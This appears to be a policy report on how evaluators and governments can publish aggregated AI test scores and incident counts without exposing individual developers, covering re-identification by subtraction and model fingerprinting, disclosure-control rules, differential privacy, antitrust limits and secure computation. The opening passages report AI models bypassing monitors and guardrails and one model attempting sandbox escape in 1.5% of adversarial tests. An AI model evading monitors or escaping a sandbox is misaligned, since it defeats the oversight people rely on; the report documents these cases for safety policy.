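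Some qualifications disappeared as the story spread. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reported in its headline that AI companies "say" they are investigating tens of thousands of "rogue bot incidents", although Mills had relied on unnamed sources. The article described the incidents as cases in which models "bypassed" monitors and guardrails, which leaves out the failed attempts. It still noted that most were not known to have caused tangible harm.

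Mills also cites a figure with a proper denominator. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments with tasks the model could not solve without escaping. The 1.5% is useful for comparing Opus 5.5 with another model on the same tests, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use, where such situations should be much rarer. If one ordinary task in 1,000 put the model in that position and it behaved as it did in the tests, it would try to escape in 1.5 of every 100,000 tasks. Nobody has published how common these situations are, so the true rate could be very different.

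### What wider reporting would do to the count

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, criticises existing laws for missing the events that matter most. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and victims, even though several jurisdictions already required incident reports. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

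GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible, and rules on what data developers must keep. It proposes trials of "safe harbor" rules that would give developers some legal protection, to encourage early and candid reports. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had made the fixes.

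Others want similar changes. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which already includes near misses. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published its own recommendations for new AI safety legislation on 18 November.

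The statistical case for counting near misses is strong, because 300 near misses a year can reveal a trend that three catastrophes can't, if definitions and detection stay the same. The main objection is that an office receiving tens of thousands of reports might overlook the few that mattered, so it would need to assign severity levels and publish a separate count for each. Near misses are also an imperfect guide to disasters, because developers may reduce the common minor failures without affecting the rare serious ones.

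Most of GovAI's proposals would increase the number of reported incidents even if AI systems behaved no worse. If California widened its definition of an incident, the office could avoid a false alarm by publishing totals under both the old and new definitions for the first few years.

The office can already publish more than a bare total, because its reporting form must ask for the date of an incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office could use these answers to count incidents by type and by the date they happened, and to separate internal use from public use. It could also publish how many developers the law covers and how many filed a report.

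The form does not have to ask how many runs a developer carried out or what share it monitored. Developers may regard those numbers as trade secrets, and publishing them in broad bands would not help much, because 200 incidents in "1 to 10 million runs" could mean a rate anywhere from 0.002% to 0.02%. The office could instead collect exact numbers in confidence and publish only the combined rate, if enough developers contributed. New York's office has a clearer basis for doing so, because its report must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

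## How can a reader identify an unnamed system?

Readers may be able to work backwards from a combined figure to the developers behind it. They start with a short list of candidates, because there are few leading developers and most announce their releases. They can then use dates, scores and stray remarks to rule candidates out, and can sometimes calculate a system's exact score from two averages that cover overlapping groups of systems. If the evaluator also publishes what a system wrote or did, readers can compare it with the output of systems they know.

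A reader can identify a system by combining clues, even if no single clue is enough. Suppose an evaluator could have tested any of 32 systems, released at an even rate over two years. A reader who knows the quarter of release has four candidates left. If two of the four are reasoning models and only one of those two is open, a point marked "open, reasoning" must be that system.

### Dates, scores and superlatives

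The unlabelled charts in the AI Security Institute's trends report plot many results by the model's initial release date, which developers announce. Public lists of these dates already exist. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiles public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and its dataset gives each model's release date and developer.

If a chart shows an unnamed system as a point in mid-March, readers might be able to judge its date to within a week. If the public calendar lists releases on 3, 14 and 29 March, only the 14 March release fits. The match could still be wrong, because the evaluator may have tested a system missing from that calendar. Some developers also release several sizes of a model on the same day, and then the date identifies the developer but not the system.

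Dates also link results. If every chart places a system at the same release date, readers can follow it from one chart to the next and collect its scores on several tests. Those scores form a profile, which they can compare with published results:

| System (invented) | Coding | Mathematics | Biology | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 70 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| W | 69 | 60 | 54 | 61 |
| X | 71 | 45 | 67 | 61 |

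An unnamed system with a mean score of 61 could be any of the three systems. If the evaluator publishes the unnamed system's separate scores as 70, 59 and 55, only W has similar scores on all three tests.

Real models with similar overall scores can also differ more within categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted test questions by subject, skill and cultural context, and compared pairs of models whose overall scores were within 5 points of each other. The median gap was 1.24 points overall, but between 4.5 and 5 points within categories.

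Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so ten scores are less than ten times as useful as one for identifying a system. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two underlying factors explain over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share, and that five well-chosen scores predict the rest with a median error of about 4 points. Readers also need to allow for noise, because the same model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, and by more if the testing software differs.

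A system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses can point to its developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed the effect of general ability from a large set of scores and found that the strongest remaining pattern was good results on agentic tasks with weaker ones on vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw only the list of tests recognised the pattern as Claude. The five models that fitted it best were all Anthropic's, and the five that fitted it worst were all OpenAI's. The pattern was only borderline significant, and it may not hold for models released after 2025, which the analysis didn't cover.

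Superlatives are risky because a phrase like "the first system to pass" describes exactly one system. For example, the trends report says that in 2025 the AI Security Institute tested the first model able to complete any expert-level hacking task. Readers can look up which systems led public tests at the time. In a hypothetical case, two systems led, and another page of the same report shows that one of them failed the task, which leaves only the other. "At least one system has passed" would give readers nearly the same information about risk but a weaker clue to the system's identity.

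### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose an evaluator reports a mean of 34 for five developers and, elsewhere, a mean of 30 for four of them. The five scores add up to 170 and the four to 120, so the fifth developer scored 50. For any group of n developers:

missing score = n × (mean of all n) − (n − 1) × (mean of the other n − 1)

Rounding offers limited protection. If the evaluator rounded both means to whole numbers, the missing score lies between 45.5 and 54.5, so readers still know that the fifth developer scored far above the other four. If the evaluator rounded them to one decimal place, the range is less than a point wide.

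National statistical offices have long dealt with this problem. *A layered perturbation method for the protection of tabular outputs*, from Statistics Canada, focuses on protecting two totals that differ by one unit. *Frequency tables*, a chapter in a European handbook on statistical confidentiality, warns that subtraction or other available information can in effect reduce a group to "a population of 1".

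The two averages can come from different documents, such as last year's report and an update that added a single system. One may also cover all developers and the other only American ones, when just one developer is foreign.

Some measures that make a comparison fairer also let a reader work out an unnamed system's score by subtraction. Suppose an evaluator publishes a mean of 90 for a constant panel of three developers and a mean of 80 for all four developers tested. The newcomer's score is then (4 × 80) − (3 × 90), or 50. Publishing a check of whether one system drives a result carries the same risk. In the invented table of six systems at the start of this report, the mean is 54, and it falls to 48.2 without system U. U's score is therefore (6 × 54) − (5 × 48.2), or 83. If an evaluator publishes the mean with each system left out in turn, a reader can calculate every system's score.

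### What a participant already knows

A developer that took part in the tests can remove its own result from the aggregate. If only two developers contributed, this reveals the other's score. For example, if the mean is 60 and one developer scored 50, it can infer that the other scored 70.

When there are three contributors, each can use the mean and its own score to work out only the sum of its two rivals' scores, but one more statistic can let it work out the individual scores. Suppose the mean is 55, the standard deviation (dividing by three) is 12.2, and a contributor knows that it scored 40. Its rivals' scores must add up to 125, and the standard deviation determines how far apart they are, so they scored about 55 and 70. The contributor still doesn't know which rival got which score. An outsider with the same two statistics couldn't work out any of the three scores.

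Totals can expose a developer even in a larger group if that developer accounts for most of the total. Suppose five developers report 120 incidents between them. The second-largest contributor reported 15 and believes that the three smallest reported no more than 5 together. It can then infer that the largest reported between 100 and 105. State offices that publish incident totals face this risk if one company runs far more AI agents, or monitors them far more closely, than the others.

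Participants can also combine what they know. If three of four developers shared their figures with each other, they could calculate the fourth's, and an employee who moves between companies may remember more than one result.

### Recognising a system from its output

Models differ in their wording, their formatting and the steps they take to complete a task. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) used such differences to identify the model inside an application. It sent the application eight questions, chosen because the answers vary between models but are consistent for each model, and a trained classifier matched the answers to one of 42 model versions. The method was designed to work even when the application gave the model hidden instructions. Asking for the model's name was less reliable. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, gave its name as GPT-4.

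On anonymous voting leaderboards, a voter who recognises a model can vote for it regardless of how well it answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how easily 22 models from Chatbot Arena could be identified. For each prompt, the researchers collected 50 answers from every model and trained a simple classifier to distinguish one target model from the rest by how often each word appeared. With well-chosen prompts, its accuracy exceeded 95% for most targets. A classifier that used only the length of the answer was 63–78% accurate on English prompts, compared with 50% for guessing.

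In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a language model to recognise a single target model, using imitations of that target as difficult training examples. Given one answer from the target and one from another model, the detector identified the target's answer in 91–100% of cases on questions from the leaderboard's users. A method based on word counts did so in 71–89% of cases.

Singh and colleagues used a much simpler method on the leaderboard's private models, which was to ask each one to identify itself. They linked 64 models to 10 providers and could not identify another 14. The method required no earlier samples, so it could work on models that nobody outside the company had used.

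One-word answers can be enough to identify a model. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for single words, using prompts such as "Name a sound", and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Parikh then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. Suppose one candidate gives three observed answers 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, and another gives them 20%, 30% and 10% of the time. The first candidate is 20 times as likely to produce all three (0.12 against 0.006). In a blinded trial with a different hosting company, Parikh identified all ten models. Adding instructions that the identifier didn't know about lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

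A reader may be able to identify an unnamed system from a published transcript alone, without asking the system questions. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on ordinary answers from five chatbots, and it identified the right chatbot 97% of the time.

A model's actions can also identify it. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and timing of 14 models as they browsed Wikipedia and Amazon. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) gave 24 models coding tasks that showed whether they checked their changes, how they recovered from failures and what they did when a test contradicted the instructions.

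The table shows how hard each identification was. Picking the right model out of 94 is a much stronger result than telling a target apart from one other model.

| Study | What the classifier saw | Candidates | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Answers to 8 chosen questions | 42 | Over 95% | 2% |
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | One answer to a chosen prompt | Target or another model | Over 95% for most targets | 50% |
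| Cho and Kim | Two answers to a user's question | Target or another model | 91–100% | 50% |
| Parikh | 40 one-word answers | 94 | 92.5% | 1% |
| Sun and colleagues | One ordinary answer | 5 | 97% | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Six coding runs | 24 | 91–99% | 4% |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | One browsing session | 14 | 45–96%, depending on model and task (F1, which penalises both missed and false matches) | About 7% |

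Most of these results assume the right model is on the list. When Wang and colleagues included models for which they had no reference samples, balanced accuracy was about 80%. Sun and colleagues left one chatbot at a time out of their classifier's training data. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 83% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A reader who tries to identify an unreleased system from its writing could therefore confidently name the wrong developer. Once the system is released, however, anyone can collect samples and compare them with the old transcript.

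Closely related models are also hard to tell apart. Among four sizes of the same Qwen model, Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tried the LLMmap method on models that other people had adapted from known ones, and the method ranked the true parent model first in only 5 of 22 cases. This may not protect a developer much in an aggregate report, because identifying the model family often identifies the company.

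### Publishing transcripts

An evaluator that publishes a long transcript from a public system should assume that readers can identify the system, even if its name is deleted and the text is rewritten. When Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase the answers or translate them into Chinese, a classifier trained on similarly rewritten text was still right about 91% of the time. Summarizing the answers lowered its accuracy to 58%, still almost three times the chance rate. Publishing only a short excerpt helps little, because accuracy levelled off at about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

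Readers can identify a coding agent more easily from the text accompanying its code than from the code itself. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) used features of the submission and its code to identify which of five agents had submitted a change to a software project, with an F1 score of 97%. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) studied the same 33,580 submissions and found that nearly all the identifying information was in the descriptions and commit messages (short notes explaining each change). An evaluator could therefore publish an agent's code at less risk than its explanations.

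Removing timestamps should also help, but only somewhat. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, which made the original classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions recovered most of the lost accuracy. Changing the scaffold had a larger effect. A classifier trained on one scaffold did little better than chance on another, although one trained on both worked well on both.

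Readers have less to compare when an evaluator keeps its scaffold private. If the evaluator publishes the scaffold so that others can check its results, readers can run known systems through the same software and look for one that matches the unnamed system. They can also learn from the many agent transcripts available elsewhere. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 345,667 transcripts from 21 public benchmarks and found stable behaviour attributable to the model after accounting for the task and scaffold.

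Evaluators also need to check the files they release with a report. Parikh refers to outside hosting companies by letter in the paper, but acknowledges that the released transcripts identify them. Releasing such transcripts would break a confidentiality agreement if it covered those companies' names.

### What identification costs

The harm from identifying a system depends on what readers learn by knowing its name. An unreleased system's results are valuable to competitors because they can't yet test the system themselves. Most of that value disappears when the system goes on sale, so there is then less reason to hide its name.

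A weak safeguard can remain dangerous after release. Pasquini and colleagues explain how knowing which model an application uses helps an attacker. The attacker can download an open model and develop an attack in private, or practise on a closed one through the developer's own service, where the application's owner won't notice.

The details of a weakness matter as much as the system's name. The trends report compares two systems' safeguards. The AI Security Institute broke the weaker safeguards with a publicly known method, so anyone trying known methods could have found that weakness without knowing the system's name in advance. Breaking the stronger safeguards required a new method, so that system's name alone would have been of little use to an attacker.

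Incident reports can reveal how a company uses AI internally, such as which work it gives to agents and how closely it monitors them. Outsiders can't learn this by buying access to a model, and it may remain sensitive long after the model's release.

Publishing a transcript can also leak the test's questions, even if nobody identifies the system.

Anyone with access to a public system can run a similar test, so linking its name to an ordinary coding score reveals little that a competitor couldn't find out. Identification does more harm if the evaluator used dangerous private questions or tested a version without the public safeguards. Otherwise, it mainly causes the developer some embarrassment, which is a weak reason to withhold the name.

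Readers can also identify the wrong system and blame its developer for someone else's result. The evaluator can't easily correct the mistake, because each denial shortens the list of candidates. If three developers could be behind a bad result and two truthfully deny it, readers know it belongs to the third.

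## Which statistical rules protect small groups, and what do they hide?

Statistical offices have long published totals for industries dominated by a few firms. To keep readers from working out one firm's figures, they withhold some results, round or delay others, and merge small categories into larger ones. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods. An office with data on thousands of farms can hide a few figures and still publish most of its tables, but an evaluator with results from four to six developers may have little left to publish.

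### Minimum group sizes

The simplest rule is a threshold, which sets the minimum number of contributors to any published figure. The US Census of Agriculture, for example, has withheld totals that come from fewer than three farms. Three is the lowest useful threshold, because if there are only two contributors, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. A threshold of five is safer because it still protects the other two contributors if three share their figures.

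Felix Ritchie's *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* explains that some offices treat the minimum group size as a hard limit, while others treat it as a starting point for discussing what is safe to publish. The UK's Government Analysis Function (2026), in *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys*, also allows different solutions for different datasets. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could set a low threshold for systems already on sale and a higher one for unreleased systems.

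With six developers, a threshold of three lets the evaluator publish an overall average and one kind of comparison, three developers against three. With four or five developers, the evaluator can't compare two groups, because one would have fewer than three members. A threshold of five allows an overall average for five or six developers but no comparison, and a threshold of ten rules out both.

The threshold has to count developers rather than systems. Six systems from two developers would pass a threshold of five systems, but each developer could subtract its own scores from the total and learn the other's average.

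### When one developer dominates a total

A group can be large enough and still expose its biggest member. In *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen of Ireland's Central Statistics Office list two rules for this problem besides the minimum group size. The (n, k) dominance rule withholds a total if the n largest contributors account for more than k% of it. The p% rule withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contribution to within p%. In symbols, the office suppresses the total if

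total − largest − second largest < (p/100) × largest

Suppose four developers report 80, 15, 3 and 2 incidents. Under a 10% rule, the evaluator can publish the total only if the counts other than the two largest add up to at least 10% of the largest. Here they add up to 5, which is less than 8, so the evaluator can't publish the total of 100. Otherwise, the developer with 15 incidents could subtract its own count from the total and conclude that the largest count was at most 85, which is within about 6% of the true figure. If the counts were 40, 30, 20 and 10, the two smallest would add up to 30, which is more than 4, so the evaluator could publish the total.

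*Producing Safe Tables*, a manual for disclosure-control software, calls dominance and p% rules useless for simple frequency counts, where each person or firm adds one to the total. Incident totals are different because one developer can add 80 and another 2, so an evaluator should treat each developer's incidents the way a statistical office treats each firm's sales.

The p% rule gives less protection to test scores. Suppose four developers score 90, 52, 50 and 48, for a mean of 60. The scores total 240, and 98 points remain after removing the two largest, so the mean easily passes a 10% rule. But the rule assumes that the second-ranked developer knows nothing about the two lowest scores. If that developer can estimate them to within 5% from public leaderboards, it can work out their sum, and therefore the top score, to within 4.9 points.

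A stricter version of the rule accounts for such knowledge. It assumes that rivals can estimate each other's figures to within q%, and suppresses the result if q% of the remainder is less than p% of the largest figure. Here 4.9 is less than 9, so the evaluator would withhold the mean. This version suits AI results better, because many scores for released systems are public.

### Why one hidden figure requires another

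Withholding a figure doesn't protect it if readers can work it out by subtraction. Suppose an evaluator has results from three closed developers and two open ones, and withholds the open group's mean because the group is too small. It must also withhold either the overall mean or the closed group's mean.

Tables lose more. In this invented table of incidents, a single developer reported all four cases of deception in internal use:

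| | Deception | Hacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Public use | 17 | 38 | 55 |
| Total | 21 | 59 | 80 |

Hiding only the 4 doesn't protect it, because readers can subtract 21 from 25. The evaluator must also hide the 21, and the 17, which would reveal the 4 through the first column. The 38 must be hidden too, because it would reveal the 21. Only the totals remain, and from them readers can tell that the first hidden figure is between 0 and 21.

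This is called secondary or complementary suppression. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* describes the aim as making the risky figures ambiguous enough while suppressing as little information as possible. Statistical offices use software to find the best set of figures to suppress. A table with three rows and three columns might need only four of its nine inner figures suppressed, but few AI incident tables could have that many categories with enough developers in each.

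The same check has to cover earlier publications, because readers may be able to use last year's total and a published change to calculate a figure hidden this year. The evaluator therefore needs a record of everything it has released.

Consent can make suppression unnecessary. US agricultural statisticians have been able to publish estimates that would expose a farm business, provided that every party at risk agreed. Those parties could withdraw their consent, which came up for renewal every five years. An evaluator could ask a dominant developer for the same permission, but should do so before anyone knows the results. A developer is more likely to agree when its results are good, so asking after the tests would bias the published figures towards good results.

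### Rounding, ranges, delay and merged categories

An evaluator can make a figure less precise instead of withholding it. If it rounds the mean of n scores to the nearest r points, someone who knows all but one of the scores can narrow the remaining one only to a range n × r points wide. For five developers, rounding to the nearest whole point leaves a range of 5 points, and rounding to the nearest 10 leaves a range of 50.

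Coarse rounding distorts trends. Rounding averages to the nearest 10 would turn a rise from 44 to 46 into a jump from 40 to 50, and would hide a rise from 46 to 54 entirely.

Ranges protect individual scores better when the evaluator fixes them in advance. A fixed band such as "between 25 and 50" reveals no exact score, unlike a range that runs from the group's lowest score to its highest. If all the systems fall in the same band, readers still learn that each one scored within it.

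Delaying publication protects information that loses its value with time. For example, an evaluator can wait to publish until a system is on sale and competitors can test it themselves. But AI results become outdated quickly. If the length of the hacking tasks that systems can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in early 2026, a figure published three months late is about 36% below the current level. Delay also does little to protect a system if the weakness a result reveals is still unfixed at publication.

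Merging categories brings small groups up to the threshold. An evaluator could combine biology with chemistry, or report two years of incidents together. The merged figure can change because the mix changed, and it doesn't show the result for either part. With six developers, merging open and closed systems would protect a group of two but remove the comparison that many readers want.

### Adding noise

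Differential privacy protects contributors by adding random noise, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Imagine changing one contributor's data to anything else and publishing again. For any set of possible published results, the guarantee is

probability with the real data ≤ e^ε × probability with the changed data

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much a published result can reveal. At ε = 1, a result can be at most 2.7 times as likely under one version of the data as under the other. A reader who thought two possible scores for a developer equally likely could therefore become at most 73% sure of one of them. This holds whatever else the reader knows, which none of the earlier rules can promise.

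For a mean, the evaluator can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its spread depends on how far one contributor can move the result. If each of n scores lies between 0 and 1, changing one score moves the mean by at most 1/n, so the noise needs a scale of

1/(nε)

The standard deviation is √2 times the scale. On a 100-point scale with ε = 1, the noise looks like this:

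| Scores in the mean | Standard deviation, in points | 95% of the noise falls within |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | ±75 |
| 6 | 24 | ±50 |
| 30 | 5 | ±10 |
| 100 | 1.4 | ±3 |

With four systems, the published mean would be useless, because a true mean of 50 could easily come out as 10 or 90. With 30 systems, it would still be too rough to show a change of a few points, but it could show the rise of around 40 points in the UK trends report.

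Those calculations assume that the noise protects one system's score. Protecting all of a developer's scores requires more noise, because a developer with several systems can move the mean further. If the largest developer has m of the n systems, the scale becomes m/(nε). Suppose five developers each have six of the 30 systems. Changing all six of one developer's scores can move the mean by 20 points, so the standard deviation rises from 5 points to 28, the same as for a report covering only five scores. If one developer had 12 of the 30 systems, the standard deviation would be 57 points. The evaluator could reduce it to 28 points by averaging each developer's scores first and then averaging the five results.

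A larger ε reduces the noise but weakens the guarantee. At ε = 10, the noise for four systems has a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, but a result can be up to 22,000 times as likely under one score as under another. Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee, because their ε values add up. If a developer appears in four quarterly reports at ε = 1, its combined ε is 4, and the limit on that ratio rises from 2.7 to 55.

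Incident counts cause a further difficulty because they have no natural maximum, so the evaluator has to cap each developer's contribution before it can calculate the noise. If the counts are 80, 15, 3 and 2, a cap of 20 reduces the first to 20 and the total from 100 to 40, before the evaluator adds any noise. For groups of four to six developers, differential privacy is mainly useful as a warning of how much accuracy is lost under a strong privacy guarantee. An evaluator that publishes a precise mean for so few developers can't truthfully claim to offer that guarantee.

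### When sharing averages breaks competition law

Competition law protects customers, and it can forbid an exchange of figures that every developer in it is happy with. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. For decades, companies that wanted to compare data with rivals could follow a "safety zone" set out by the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a written survey of health-care prices or wages if it met these conditions:

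- A third party, such as a government agency or university, managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers stood behind each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight.
- Recipients could not identify what any one provider charged or paid.

Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023) says that companies in many other industries relied on the same guidance. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023, and its announcement, *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements*, called the guidance "overly permissive" on information sharing. The FTC also withdrew it that July, by a vote of 3–0.

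Nothing equally clear has replaced it. The agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 the FTC and the justice department asked for comments on new guidelines, including on data sharing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July.

The best guide to the government's current view is its case against Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sent them reports based on it. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains how the reports could raise prices. A chicken processor learned how its price compared with the national average and where it ranked among sellers. If it ranked near the bottom, it knew it could charge more, because its customers would find few cheaper alternatives. According to the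 government's economist, when the reports showed that a price was low, processors were nearly twice as likely to raise it as they were to cut a price shown to be high. Pork prices fell by up to 14.7% after pork processors stopped taking part. Agri Stats settled, so no trial tested this evidence.

Many of these reports were far from anonymous, since they contained data on single companies or plants and usually came with a list of participants. But the department says that averages and anonymised data can also harm competition. If each firm can see what the others are doing collectively, it can predict how they will react, and firms that have agreed to fix prices can check whether anyone is cheating. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc.* (2026), quotes a chicken company's chief executive telling investors in 2009 that the data showed "nobody's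 going to ramp up" production, a statement about the whole industry that was useful to a competitor even though it named no one.

Something similar could happen in AI if four developers privately shared the average number of weeks until their next release. A developer rushing to finish could learn that its rivals are months away, and then slow down or keep its prices high. The average would not reveal any one developer's schedule, but customers would still lose some of the benefit of competition. The slowdown might also improve safety, which makes the legal question difficult.

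A federal court gave final approval to the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with Agri Stats in September 2026 (Clough, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*, 2026). The settlement binds only Agri Stats, but Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) calls it the department's most detailed account yet of the limits of lawful comparison. Most of the company's statistics must use data from at least three processors, none supplying more than 70% of the data in the report, and the data must be at least 45 days old on average. Any category its subsidiary adds to its price reports normally needs five processors, none with more than 50% of sales.

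The table applies these limits and the 10% rule to four invented sets of incident counts, each adding up to 100.

| Rule | 80, 15, 3, 2 | 60, 38, 1, 1 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 24, 22, 20, 18, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 contributors | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| 10% rule | Suppress | Suppress | Publish | Publish |
| Agri Stats, most reports (3 contributors, maximum 70%) | Suppress | Publish | Publish | Publish |
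| Agri Stats, new price categories (5 contributors, maximum 50%) | Suppress | Suppress | Suppress | Publish |
| Former safety zone (5 contributors, maximum 25%) | Suppress | Suppress | Suppress | Publish |

The second set passes the 70% limit, but the developer with 38 incidents could calculate that the largest count was at most 62, which is within about 3% of the true count. An evaluator that copied the settlement's main limit would therefore also need a p% rule. The former safety zone's 25% limit is very strict for a group this small, because five developers can meet it only if none is much larger than the rest.

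Some of the settlement's terms conflict with good statistical practice. Agri Stats may no longer report how many companies contributed to a figure, but readers of an AI report need that number to judge an average. The department also regards reliable, recent data as riskier because competitors can act on it with more confidence, though readers need such data to know how safe AI is.

Publishing the results removes part of the problem. The department objected that Agri Stats refused to sell its data to grocery stores and restaurants, which could have used it to negotiate. The settlement requires the company to offer most reports to anyone interested. A free public report on AI gives customers and competitors the same information. The old safety-zone statement also said that public surveys that providers did not start might raise no concern, depending on the circumstances. A government institute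 that tests released systems and publishes its own averages is therefore in a much better position than an industry body that shares members' figures privately.

Antitrust risk also depends on what the data describes. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from autumn 2026, compares sharing vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques with sharing information about cybersecurity threats. The agencies said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise concerns if companies designed it properly. Discussing model capabilities, release dates or training spending is riskier. An aggregate of incidents is therefore safer than one of unreleased systems' scores.

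Several current and former officials doubt that AI developers need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. The head of the justice department's antitrust division offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, and the department has a procedure for reviewing proposed arrangements in advance. Most of the experts who answered the question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) calls information sharing overwhelmingly good for competition and the old safety zone sensible. That may be true of most exchanges, but competitors can draw conclusions from an average especially easily in a market with four or five leading developers.

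The risk also exists outside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the UK's competition authority opened an investigation in February 2026 into whether large hotel chains had shared information through a data provider. EU authorities can pursue companies for exchanging information without showing that they had a formal agreement.

### Computing a total without seeing the inputs

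Developers may be reluctant to give their figures even to a trusted evaluator. Secure multi-party computation lets them calculate a joint result without one. According to *Privacy-Preserving Collaboration Using Cryptography*, a US government guide, the method guarantees that no party learns anything except the result.

Suppose three developers have had 7, 12 and 5 incidents. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

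| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Adds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's incidents | 40 | −55 | 22 | 7 |
| B's incidents | −13 | 31 | −6 | 12 |
| C's incidents | 9 | 18 | −22 | 5 |
| Sum announced | 36 | −6 | −6 | 24 |

Each developer adds the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 24, the correct total, although no developer has seen another's number. Real systems draw the pieces from a fixed range and wrap around at the end of that range, so a single piece reveals nothing about the number it came from.

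*SCRAM* (Vaikuntanathan, Weitzner and colleagues, 2020) presents a platform, developed by researchers at MIT, that uses secure computation to measure cyber risk across companies, which often prefer not to discuss attacks. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the platform computes on the companies' encrypted data, and each company then uses its secret key to help decrypt only the result. The results were detailed enough to identify hardware inventories and boundary defences, such as firewalls, as areas that needed further study.

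Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* says the framework also keeps each company's participation confidential. That would be harder in AI, where anyone could guess most of the participants in a study of leading developers. Unlocking the total also requires every company's key, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result could block it by withholding its key.

Secure computation hides the inputs, but participants can still work some of them out by subtracting one total from another, or their own figures from a total. They therefore still need thresholds and dominance rules, which they could build into the calculation so that it returns "withheld" when a total fails the p% rule. Competition law also still applies, because it deals with what competitors learn from the result.

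The method also can't verify that inputs are true. A developer with 20 incidents could enter 2, and the others couldn't detect this. That developer could add the missing 18 back to the total, so it alone would know the real figure. Agri Stats avoided this problem by taking data directly from its customers' accounting systems and auditing them. For test scores, the evaluator could digitally sign each result when it runs the test, and the calculation could accept only signed results. Incidents are harder to verify because an evaluator can't sign for an event that a developer never recorded.

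### The outlier that the rules hide

Statistical offices treat an unusually large firm as a confidentiality problem because readers could recognise it from its figure, but in AI safety the outlier may be the system people most need to know about.

Suppose five developers' systems complete 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% and 60% of a set of harmful tasks. The mean is about 13%. Without the two largest scores, the other three total 4 points, which is less than 10% of the largest score, so a 10% rule prevents publication. If all five systems had scored 13%, the evaluator could have published almost the same mean. The rule therefore blocks the mean when a single system is much more dangerous than the others. Publishing it would not help much either, because readers could not tell the two cases apart.

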